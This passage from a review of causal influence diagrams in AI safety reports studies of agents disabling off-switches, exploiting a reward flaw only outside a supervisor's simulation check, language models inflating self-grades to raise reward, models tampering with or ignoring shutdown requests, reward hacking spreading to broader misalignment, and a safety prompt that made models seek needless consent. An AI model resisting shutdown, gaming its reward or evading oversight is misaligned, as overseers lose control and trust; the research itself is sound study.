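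*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes two versions of Sarsa. The "empirical" version, used in the calculation above, learns from the action that actually happened. The "virtual" version uses the action its policy would have chosen if nobody had intervened. Virtual Sarsa still learns about its own policy, but it gives the step into the interruption cell a value of 7, just as Q-learning does. This shows that an earlier explanation, that Q-learning can learn about a different policy from the one it follows while Sarsa learns about its own, doesn't identify the deciding factor.

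### Predictions for four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt represent interventions by adding a function P_A(a | π, s) to a Markov decision process. The function gives the probability of action a when an agent with policy π is in state s. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

An agent might avoid interference in two ways. It might steer towards states with less interference, for example by disabling its off-switch, or it might choose a policy that makes interference less likely at the present step, for example by appearing harmless to an inspector. Diagrams of these incentives show that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither, while empirical Sarsa has only the first. An evolution strategy, which tries variations on a policy and keeps those with the highest total reward, has both.

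They tested these predictions in three small environments. One was a gridworld with an off-switch that the agent could disable. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made most of its later actions random. The third let the agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward added 1 in either. Before any real work, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, which gave a reward of −3.

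| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky | Learned behaviour in the simulation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and has to abort |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and has to abort |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Completes the task in simulation but exploits the flaw in reality |

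In the simulation test, each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. But in the off-switch test, virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies in some runs, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to its fixed learning rate.

These results are good evidence for incentive analysis, but the predictions required a different diagram for each type of algorithm. A diagram of the real environment would have correctly predicted that the evolution strategy disables the off-switch, but it would have made the same prediction for Q-learning, which does not disable it. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, each learning rule makes its own causal assumptions, and these determine the agent's incentives.

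Q-learning doesn't disable the off-switch because it ignores changes to its actions, and it drinks the whisky for the same reason. A designer can avoid this by recording the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, so that the random movements count as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best agents in the simulation test, even though they receive the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

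It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models, which developers often train with policy-gradient methods. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in an additional experiment with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favoured whichever actions the agent's policy made less likely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action, which led the environment to usually pick a better one, and earned an average of 0.55. Q-learning and the two kinds of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the best two actions and earned −0.54. Its behaviour matched none of the other algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation for future work.

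### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting used REINFORCE to train two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Over 500 rounds, the models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic or summarised news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

- In the control version, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
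- In the "selfgrade" version, the model's grade was its reward.

The last two versions used the same self-evaluation prompts, so any difference between them should come from linking the grade to the reward rather than from asking a model to grade itself.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while accuracy, measured as similarity to a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 in the control version. The models also overrated their summaries when the grades had no effect, so only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap between grades and accuracy is attributable to the reward. For film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it wasn't. Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and tamper with its reward at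 the same time.

The incentive analysis predicted that linking the grade to the reward would inflate the grade, but not by how much or why the effect was largest for summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that the certain reward from a high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous and honest work is less likely to score well. The result shows that selection for reward can produce reward-seeking behaviour, but it doesn't establish what the models aim at. Training directly reinforced writing a high grade, so a model may have learned only to do that. A stronger test would give the trained models a new task in which a different action controls the reward.

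### Shutdown requests in the middle of a task

Palisade Research tested how language models respond to shutdown by placing the shutdown mechanism inside the environment where the model was working. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading models tampered with the mechanism to complete an unfinished task. It is disputed whether these tests show self-preservation or merely an attempt to finish the task.

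Self-preservation and task completion need not be competing explanations, since a system may protect itself only so that it can finish its work, like Omohundro's chess robot. Alternatively, the model may have received two conflicting instructions and treated the task as more important. If so, clearer wording should remove most of the resistance. If the model valued survival for its own sake, it should resist even with no work left to finish.

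Biyani and colleagues provide some evidence on this question. They took records of AI agents at work, cut each record off at some point and inserted a request to stop. This resembles the intervention in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience, because the request arrives regardless of what the agent had done beforehand. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from a trusted operator. The researchers blocked any commands it issued to continue the task.

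The records came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). Combining seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six wordings and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. An agent that cared only about completing its task would have ignored every request it could, so the diagram for such an agent allows for these failures but predicts far more of them.

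The signature check made a large difference. In a separate set of tests, the requests arrived as ordinary text with no way to verify them. Biyani and colleagues also placed 32 unauthorised requests per model in data that the model read during its task, where the correct response was to keep working:

| Model | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, without it | Wrongly stopped, out of 32 |
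|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored many genuine requests when it couldn't verify them, but it also ignored all but one of the unauthorised ones. Gemini did the reverse. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the request. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signature check, because the tests without it also interrupted each combination of task and wording at only one point and left out a reminder that verification was available.

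Doubt about the request can't explain every failure, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Another language model classified the reasons that models gave, and the most common on SWE-chat was that the task came first, at 25.8%. In another 18.5% of non-compliant responses, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake with the controls than resistance. None of the named categories concerned the model's own survival, though the stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

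The wording of the request also mattered. In the tests with a signature check, models were most likely to comply when told that the task had been cancelled and their changes would not be used. This fits the task-completion explanation, because a model has nothing to gain by continuing a cancelled task, whereas one that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist. Some models treated a warning about their token budget (a limit on how much text they could process) as a reason to finish quickly. Without the signature check, this warning produced the most failures, 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. In Hudson's experiment with a shutdown monitor, behavior also depended on the goal in the prompt.

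The effect of progress through the task was less consistent. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, which is consistent with a tendency to finish work that is almost done. But on Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated the requests as suspicious less often.

Models might also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other language models estimated how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. Their average score for SWE-chat records was 0.43 before the shutdown request was added and 0.79 after, while records from the other two sources scored above 0.9 in both cases. Records from real use scored 0.81, so the request did not make the SWE-chat records look more like tests than real use does.

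All these tests measure whether models obey a shutdown request they have already received. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would appear fully compliant. Their results are therefore evidence about how models respond to shutdown instructions, not about whether models try to control those instructions. The Palisade tests come closer to the second question because they gave models a chance to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues also gave models goals in the prompt, so their results don't show how a model that acquired a harmful goal in training would behave.

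### What reward hacking teaches a model

MONA's loan experiment showed that a language model can learn to exploit a reward when training reinforces doing so. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early study from Anthropic, tested whether such a model then behaves badly in other situations. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, then gave it an opportunity to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The low rate gives some support to Turner's view, since the model had learned to exploit loopholes but rarely pursued the reward itself.

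Anthropic returned to the subject in 2025 with work on what models learn from reward hacking during training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) cites recent evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment generalises to broader misalignment. Incentive analysis neither predicts this nor rules it out. A diagram of only a coding task can show that a model would gain by exploiting faulty tests, but not how the model will later treat an unrelated request, because two policies that earn the same reward on the coding task can behave very differently elsewhere.

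## The arguments for and against one framework

The claim that incentive analysis can solve all five safety problems needs four premises:

1. Each problem arises because an optimal policy gains by influencing something or by responding to it.
2. A causal diagram reveals this gain.
3. Designers can remove the gain by changing the agent's objective.
4. Training on the new objective produces a system that follows it.

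If all of these were true, designers could use the same procedure every time. They would draw the diagram, find the harmful path, cut it and train the system.

### Testing the argument on the five problems

The premise about gains fits some problems, since an agent may gain by blocking its off-switch, exploiting a bad reward rule, rewriting its reward function or leaving its box. It doesn't fit side effects, which are harmful changes that the agent doesn't need. It also doesn't fit a goal corrupted by a bug or a hacker, or the gradual damage that a nearly rational agent may do to itself through mistakes that no optimal policy would make.

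One could repair the premise by counting missing incentives as well as harmful ones. An agent that is indifferent to its off-switch has no reason to keep it working, and an agent crossing a room may have no reason to walk around a vase. But designers would then have to give the agent a reason to behave well, which requires them to specify good behaviour. Cutting a path to remove a harmful incentive only requires them to know what the agent should leave alone.

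The premise about diagrams holds best for reward tampering, because the interference has its own path to the reward. It holds less well for reward gaming, where the harmful and intended behaviour use the same path. For side effects, the criterion flags nearly everything the agent can affect. A diagram shows why an agent might have an incentive to leave its box, but not whether the box has an unknown fault. For the off-switch, a diagram can show that the agent's decision may depend on the instruction, but not that the agent will obey.

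Changing the objective has equally mixed results. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to inflate its later rewards, but cutting the path that lets an agent game its reward would also remove its reason to do its task. The redesigned recommender still made its user's opinions extreme, even though it had no incentive to change them. Utility indifference leaves an agent with no reason to keep its overseers informed. Ending the episode when the door opens removes a boxed agent's reason to leave only if the agent's model of the world matches the designers' diagram.

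The premise about training applies equally to all five problems, and the theorems about incentives don't support it. Everitt and colleagues say their work on reward tampering deals only with "outer alignment", which is whether the training process aims at the right thing. Whether the trained system adopts that aim is a separate question, called "inner alignment". The gridworld experiments showed that Q-learning and an evolution strategy can respond to the same off-switch in opposite ways.

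The argument is therefore strongest for deliberate reward tampering, where designers can cut the harmful path without removing the agent's reason to work. Even there, the argument depends on the premise about training.

### What a common notation offers

The shared definitions in a single framework are useful even if no single repair works everywhere, because researchers who use them must state what a method achieves. Everitt and colleagues complain that this was often unclear in earlier work. For example, Orseau and Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent by how well it performs without interruptions, but didn't explain how this affects its incentives. Hibbard explained only for particular cases how rewards based on an agent's model of the world would solve the delusion-box problem. Redrawing such proposals as diagrams revealed the conditions they need, including a reward function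 that nobody else can inspect and react to.

Another advantage is that some of the conclusions don't weaken as agents become more capable. A missing path that rules out an instrumental control incentive rules it out for every policy, however capable the agent is. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe their remedies for tampering as robust to any increase in capability. A monitor that recognises known kinds of tampering doesn't offer this guarantee, because a more capable agent may find a new kind.

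However, this depends on why the path is missing. Greater capability won't put back a variable that designers have removed from the objective, but it may create a path that was missing only because the agent was too weak to influence the variable. A diagram of Super Mario with no arrow from the player's moves to the score-keeping code would be right for most players, but wrong for one that found the bug that lets moves change that code.

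### Comparing two safety proposals

A common notation also makes it possible to compare whole proposals. Reward modelling and CIRL are both ways to build an agent that learns what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person gives feedback, such as ratings or demonstrations, and a learned model uses it to assign rewards. In CIRL, the person and the agent act in the same environment and share the same rewards, but only the person knows what the rewards are. In their 2019 survey of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues draw both as variations on the diagram of a Markov decision process:

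| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Path from preferences to reward | preferences → feedback → reward | preferences → reward |
| What the person's behaviour affects | Later rewards | The next state of the world |
| Whether the agent sees its rewards | Yes | No, not even at the end |

In reward modelling, the feedback also depends on what the agent has done. The diagram therefore has a path from the agent's action through the feedback to later rewards, so the agent might gain by steering the feedback. In CIRL, no path leads from the agent's actions to the person's preferences, so the agent can't change what counts as success. It might still gain by influencing what the person does, because the person's actions affect the next state.

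This comparison is clearer than one in prose, but it leaves out Carey's main objection to CIRL. The diagram shows that the reward depends on the person's preferences and that the agent sees the person's actions. It doesn't show how the agent interprets those actions, so it would look the same for an agent with a sign error in its model of human values.

The survey also covers debate, in which two systems argue for competing answers and a user decides which system earns the reward. Each system's statements affect its reward through the user's judgement, so each has a reason to persuade the user whether or not its answer is right. Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" were harder to represent. Drexler expects many specialised services to work together, each with its own short-term goal. Everitt and colleagues could draw each service as an agent, but found that the system as a whole did not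 naturally fit an agent-centred approach.

### Two repairs that recur

Researchers developed several remedies for reward tampering without using causal diagrams. In a later progress report, Everitt and colleagues found that each of these remedies removes a harmful causal path in one of two ways.

One way is to base the objective on a value that the agent has already observed, which its next action can't alter. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function does this. The other way is to base it on a latent variable (one the agent can't observe directly) that the agent also can't influence. In CIRL, this variable is what the person wants.

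Suppose a company wants to stop its recipe recommendation system from manipulating customers' ratings. The company could score each recipe against the tastes that a customer reported on a sign-up form. The system would then gain nothing by influencing later ratings, but it would also have no reason to find out whether the customer had filled in the form carelessly. If the company instead scored recipes against the customer's real tastes and treated ratings as evidence of them, the system would have a reason to keep learning. But it would infer those tastes incorrectly if it misunderstood how people rate recipes. This approach also assumes that the recipes don't change the customer's real tastes.

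Everitt and colleagues describe similar drawbacks. Using an earlier value can make an agent's goals inconsistent over time and leave it with no incentive to learn, while using a latent variable requires the agent to infer something it can't see. They expect the better choice to depend on the context, and think combining the two may sometimes work better than either alone.

Both repairs also appear outside reward tampering. The redesigned recommender uses its user's initial opinions, and the robot in the off-switch game tries to serve a human utility it can't observe. But neither repair covers every case. The boxed agent BoMAI has no incentive to leave its box because its objective excludes later episodes, and the counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. In reward gaming, replacing a bad reward with an earlier version of it doesn't help.

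### A diagram as part of the prompt

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw an influence diagram of its own task. The model builds the diagram by calling functions based on PyCID, a software library for influence diagrams. An automatic check looks for structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts. The prompt then includes the diagram as text, with instructions for the model to find its current stage in it and consider how to act more safely and helpfully. After each step, the model can revise the diagram.

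They tested the method on models from 2024. One benchmark, RedCode-Exec, contains 4,050 cases in which a coding agent might run or write harmful code. GPT-4o refused 18% of these with an ordinary prompt, 31% with an existing safety prompt and 47% with the diagram. Attacks succeeded in 70%, 54% and 42% of cases respectively. In a test on an emulated phone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of high-risk tasks when it used a diagram. But the method made GPT-4o and Claude up to 14% worse at completing low-risk tasks, mainly because they asked for the user's consent before reading text messages. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes openly harmful requests, the method's advantage over existing safety prompts was smaller.

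These results suggest that thinking about a task as a decision problem can help a model notice risks, but they don't test the theorems about incentives. The automatic check covers only the diagram's form, so a diagram that leaves out the main danger can still pass. The comparison with other prompts also doesn't separate the effect of the diagram's arrows from that of telling the model to think harder about consequences.

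### Known causes and fixed mechanisms

An analyst who draws a diagram has to know what causes what, and watching the agent may not be enough to show this. Carey gives an example in which a decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and the utility is W + D. Another model could leave out the arrow from W to the utility and define the utility as 2D. Both models give a utility of 0 when D is 0 and 2 when D is 1.

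The two models nevertheless imply different incentives. Suppose the agent chooses 1, but W takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0. In the first model, the utility falls from 2 to 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on W. In the second, the utility stays at 2, so the agent has no such incentive. The only way to tell which model is correct is to set W independently of the decision and see whether the utility changes.

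The causal structure also has to stay fixed, in a sense illustrated by *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which returns to the recommender that earns its reward from predicted clicks. Designers would often build the click predictor from past user data. If people began to respond to posts differently, the new data would change the predictor, and the recommender would then learn to choose different posts. The system therefore adapts to how its posts influence opinions, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign of goal-directed influence. Yet the original diagram has no path from the influenced opinions to the reward.

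Kenton and colleagues believe the diagram's designers probably had in mind a different kind of predictor, which avoids this problem. But the diagram is the same for both kinds, so the analyst can't tell from it alone whether the system is safe. They conclude that the graphical method is reliable only if no function in the model changes in response to another, apart from the agents' own decision rules. They think this condition is often reasonable, but it does not hold for a predictor that designers retrain on the behaviour it is meant to predict.

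### The strength of an incentive and the choice of variables

Even a correct diagram doesn't show which incentives are stronger. Suppose an agent can write its overseer an accurate report, which raises the agent's utility by 5 because the overseer makes better decisions, or a flattering one, which raises it by 1. If the numbers were swapped, the agent would gain more from flattery, but the diagram would be the same.

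The analysis also depends on which variables the diagram includes. In their 2019 survey, Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram of a Markov decision process can represent the state of the world as a single node or show the reward function separately. Both diagrams can be accurate, but only the more detailed one has a separate path for tampering. In the simpler one, an agent that rewrites its reward function and an agent that does its work both affect the reward through the state.

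Adding detail to a diagram doesn't always help. In an actor-critic system, the critic scores the actor's choices. Christiano pointed out in 2019 that an apparently reasonable diagram of such a system would show no incentive to influence the world, although the system is clearly trying to. Kenton and colleagues trace the mistake to treating only the critic as an agent. A correct detailed diagram has two agents, so the single-agent definitions don't apply. If the diagram combines the actor and critic into one agent and leaves out the scores, the expected incentive appears.

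### Where an agent ends

Researchers call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent might change its own memory, code and hardware, which makes it hard to say where the agent ends and its environment begins. Demski and Garrabrant reviewed the resulting problems in 2019. Everitt and colleagues treat reward tampering as one of them, because people often think of the process that produces the reward as part of the agent.

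An influence diagram can include separate nodes for the reward function, the agent's memory and the code the agent will run at the next step. But each diagram still contains a decision node that represents a free choice, and the analyst has to decide which part of the physical system makes that choice.

Kenton and colleagues propose using experiments to determine whether a system is an agent. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

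Their method gives every variable a "mechanism", which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The ground is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

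and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters change the mechanism for the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and give the mouse time to learn this. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice makes it slip three-quarters of the time.

These responses identify the mouse's movement as a decision. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenters can make its chance of getting cheese independent of its position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must always choose optimally, and experimenters must be able to change each mechanism in ways that the agents can learn about.

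A policy that has stopped learning usually fails Kenton and colleagues' test for being an agent, because it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. The training process passes, because training in the changed world would produce a different policy. This result supports the use of diagrams to analyse training, but it conflicts with the 2019 survey, in which Everitt and colleagues treat the fixed policy as an agent because this helps to predict what it will do. A language model might pass the test after training if it changed its plan when told that a command now had a different effect.

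### Where the answer stops

The procedure can identify agents only after an analyst has chosen the variables. If the analyst leaves out the variable that an agent cares about, the procedure labels that variable's causes as the agent's goals instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice. They give some advice, such as that experimenters should know how to measure and change each variable, but they offer no general method for choosing.

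The procedure can also merge agents that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to CIRL, it classified the human and the robot as a single agent. This is a serious limitation for studying the off-switch problem, which is whether the robot will accept the human's decision.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and the same causal system can be described with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent in one description of a mouse looking for cheese and none in the other. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure is hard to apply in practice and that it divides systems into agents and non-agents, with nothing in between.

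Their alternative measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For example, a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if it always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

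This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, but the score still depends on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if the measured goal is to take the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would not be very informative. If a system is aiming at something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. They suggest that studying a network's internal workings could eventually help, but in 2024 they considered this research too immature to replace measurements of behaviour.

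### Carey's assessment

Carey, who helped develop the framework, judged in 2024 that it had made questions about AI safety more precise and organised. For example, path-specific objectives gave a single description of remedies that researchers had devised separately for problems with users' preferences and training data. But Carey called the framework only a partial success as a guide to designing safe systems, because few people had tried to use it in practical experiments.

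Carey thinks one reason is that designers often lack the causal knowledge they need. To stop a recommender from manipulating preferences, they must know either how the system represents the manipulation or how preferences would develop naturally. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can achieve its goals across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Designers might therefore be able to use such an agent's causal model.

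Carey doubts that this will be easy. Real systems can't cope with every possible change, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have a causal model. If they do have one, it may be spread over millions of numerical weights that people can't readily interpret or alter. Carey suggests testing whether advanced systems contain causal models, as researchers have begun to do with programs that play chess and Othello. Even if designers could extract the model and use it to build a safer system, the new system might perform worse than the old one.

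Measuring the strength of an incentive is also difficult, because it requires comparing two courses of events that can't both happen. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent could make this comparison with its own model. Carey concludes that researchers will need either further assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

### A shared language without a shared solution

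A middle position is to use the same notation for every problem without expecting the same remedy to work for all of them. An analyst uses a diagram to state a problem and its assumptions, then looks for a remedy wherever one is available. The remedy may be removing a path from the diagram for reward tampering, a mathematical proof about the surrounding software for containment, or an agent with incomplete preferences for shutdown. Reward gaming requires better information about what people want, which no change to the diagram can supply.

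The diagrams are still useful on this view, even if the important work happens elsewhere. Their shared notation helps to reveal when a remedy for one problem makes another worse. For example, a penalty for changing users' opinions gives a recommender a new incentive to control those opinions. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function accepts corrections from its users but won't defend itself against hackers. A designer who analysed each problem in a separate formalism could easily miss these interactions.

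The notation may have to change as well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* recommends redrawing other safety proposals in its own style, with either one diagram or separate diagrams for learning and planning. Using two diagrams should make the role of machine learning more explicit, which a diagram of an ideal agent leaves out.

Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then searching for applications. Carey's example is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Researchers could use response incentives to identify which observations and internal weights would affect an optimal agent's decision if changed. They would still have to measure how much each one mattered and find out whether the system could explain its reasons.
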